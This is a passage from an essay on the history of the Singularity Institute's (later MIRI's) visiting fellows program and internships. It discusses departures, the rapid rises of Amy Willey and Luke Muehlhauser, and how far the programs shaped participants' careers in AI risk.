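She had been writing about logical uncertainty on LessWrong before she became an associate, so the role didn't lead her to the subject. It may have kept her in touch with the Institute until there was a job for her there.

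Timelines Wiki calls the visiting fellows program "a key method of recruitment for future MIRI researchers". This fits 2012 quite well, when Sotala and Helm were both among the eight people the Institute thanked for their research. But of the 14 people on the later staff page, not counting associates and advisers, only Fallenstein has a documented place in any of the programs. Some turnover is normal over ten years or more, and a few of the others may have visited the house without being recorded. Still, the Institute seems to have found most of its later researchers in other ways.

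### People who left

No fellow is on record as having lost interest in AI risk and moved on to something else. The record is almost certainly incomplete, because people rarely announce that they have stopped thinking about a subject. Dozens of people passed through the house, and it would be very strange if all of them had stayed interested.

The best-documented departures are those of people in management roles. Jasen Murray, who managed the visiting fellows on the same terms as de Blanc and Rayhawk, left for a business opportunity in 2011. It is unclear what the business was or whether he kept up his interest in AI.

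Michael Vassar left the Singularity Institute to co-found MetaMed, a company that reviewed the medical literature for individual clients, most of them wealthy. Jaan Tallinn was his partner, and Peter Thiel invested $500,000.

MetaMed was unrelated to AI, but it continued Vassar's earlier attempt at the Institute to set up a panel of experts on subjects such as diet. In a comment on Karnofsky's notes, which are on Open Philanthropy's website, Murray wrote that the panel would also run experiments, with young scientists who wouldn't have to teach or apply for grants. The staff hoped the panel would show that there was a general skill of making sense of the world. A company that did the same work for paying patients could also test this. Vassar would probably have said that his aim hadn't changed. His new project also drew the attention of two men the Institute had named as its biggest supporters,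 although both could afford to back more than one project.

Vassar had been president and never a fellow, so he doesn't count towards any share of participants who left. But his case shows how hard it is to distinguish related work from unrelated work. The Institute had encouraged its visitors to believe that rationality was useful for everything, and someone who took this seriously could see almost any later job as a continuation of their work there.

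### The office interns

Two of the most successful careers at the Institute began with internships outside the fellows program. Amy Willey, later Amy Willey Labenz, arrived in September 2009 to do administrative work and uncovered the $118,803 embezzlement two months later. According to Timelines Wiki, she noticed discrepancies in the accounts that others had missed, which led to an internal investigation. The wiki has no details on how the theft worked or how much money the Institute recovered.

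The loss would have paid for nearly eight months of the visiting fellows program at its 2011 cost. Salamon opened the rolling program a few weeks after the discovery, offering room and board but no regular stipend. The Institute may have lacked the money for stipends, but it could equally have wanted people who would come without them.

The Institute made Willey its chief compliance officer in December 2009 and chief operating officer in April 2010, about seven months after she arrived. She was also executive producer of the Singularity Summits from 2010 to 2012. Her case is a good argument for taking on interns, but not for housing researchers together, because she did ordinary office work carefully and the organisation evidently had too little of that.

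Luke Muehlhauser rose even faster, from intern in April 2011 to executive director in November. In August, Yudkowsky described him as a "Singularity Institute Visiting Fellow", although the program had closed the month before he arrived.

Yudkowsky asked readers to pay Muehlhauser's salary, saying the Institute "desperately needs someone who is not me" to write about cognitive science. In about four months, Muehlhauser had worked on the two rationality camps, written an FAQ on the singularity and set up a website for academics about the intelligence explosion. Under the appeal, individual readers reported giving $10,000, $2,000 and $1,000.

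One camp participant thought Muehlhauser would change how the Institute dealt with people. He could tell someone they were wrong in a way that made them feel smarter, whereas Yudkowsky "will simply turn away". The participant also said that the camp exhausted all the instructors but that Muehlhauser never showed it.

Yudkowsky had a list of papers for Luke Muehlhauser to write, but Muehlhauser went on to run MIRI until 2015, when Nate Soares succeeded him. While director, Muehlhauser wrote on MIRI's blog that supporters kept telling him the staff seemed very smart but that they had no idea what the staff did all day. He thought the complaint was fair and began publishing monthly progress reports. In 2013 and 2014 MIRI also published 75 interviews with experts on AI safety and related subjects, until Muehlhauser decided they were bringing diminishing returns.

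The fellows program may have indirectly helped the Institute find its next director, Muehlhauser. Helm, who persuaded him to apply, had been at the Santa Clara house a year earlier. The program deserves some credit if the house brought Helm to the Institute and nobody else would have persuaded Muehlhauser, but both conditions are guesses. Muehlhauser was already writing for LessWrong readers, so the Institute would probably have noticed him eventually.

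### How much to credit to the programs

Even a complete list of the participants' later careers wouldn't show what the programs had changed. The Institute sought people who were already passionate about reducing existential risk, and many of them would probably have gone on to do something about it without the programs.

A list of participants' later careers is not enough to measure the program's effect, which also depends on what they would have done if they had not taken part. Suppose six of ten fellows later work on AI risk. The program added one person to the field if five of the six would have done so anyway, and four if only two would have.

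Comparing the visiting fellows with applicants who nearly got in would be a fair way to estimate the effect of a stay in Santa Clara. The Institute recorded who nearly got into its one-week camp in 2011, but it doesn't seem to have done this for the visiting fellows. There were so few fellows that the comparison would have been rough anyway.

Several of the researchers in the table were also working with the Institute before a program could have helped them. Shulman had been in contact with it since at least 2005, and de Blanc proved the first version of his theorem in 2007. Rayhawk was travelling with Salamon when she recruited Blume. Herreshoff, one of the associates, had worked with the Institute on and off for five years before his appointment. For these people the programs mostly provided a room, some money or a title. A room and $1,500 a month can greatly help someone doing unpaid research,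 but they don't explain why these researchers chose the subject.

Of the participants' own accounts, Blume's is the most detailed. He decided to leave physics after one conversation with Salamon, before he had spent a day in the house, and Yudkowsky's essays had been influencing him for longer than that. The program probably still helped him act on the decision, because Salamon could offer him a place to work on existential risk. A student who becomes convinced that he should do that work, but has nowhere to do it, may well go back to the laboratory.

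The Swedish developer's comments under *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* support a similar reading. He was interested before the summer but only looked for work in the Bay Area afterwards. It's hard to imagine him moving so far for people he knew only from the internet. The intern who liked the library said talking to people in the house had been much more motivating than following the same ideas online.

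Other people praised their visits without mentioning a change of direction. thomaswc wrote an FAQ about his month as a visiting fellow because so many people had asked him how he liked it, and he said that he did. The visitor who stayed for two weeks kept his plan to earn money and donate it.

Participants in the one-week camp reported more changes, but hardly any of the changes involved AI. One participant wrote under *Help Fund Lukeprog at SIAI* that he had used the rough calculations he practised at the camp to decide to finish school early. He was also earning more and had saved over $1,000 that summer by negotiating, and he called these direct results of what he had learned. He stayed in California for the summer to talk to people around the Institute. He may be right about the camp's effects, but a confident young man who has just spent a week among people he admires is likely to have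 a good summer whatever he was taught, and to give the week some of the credit.

A sceptic in the same discussion thought that if the camp's participants did well, it would mostly show that the Institute was good at picking people who were going to succeed. He added that this was an important skill in itself. Salamon replied that the organisers hadn't been selecting for room to grow, which the younger applicants probably had more of.

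The sceptic's point applies even better to the fellows and interns. An organisation that couldn't tell from an email whether someone would be useful could have them in the house for a few months and find out. The internship may not have made Muehlhauser more capable, but it let the Institute watch him work for about four months before asking donors to pay his salary. One of his colleagues gave his record of finishing projects as a reason to hire him.
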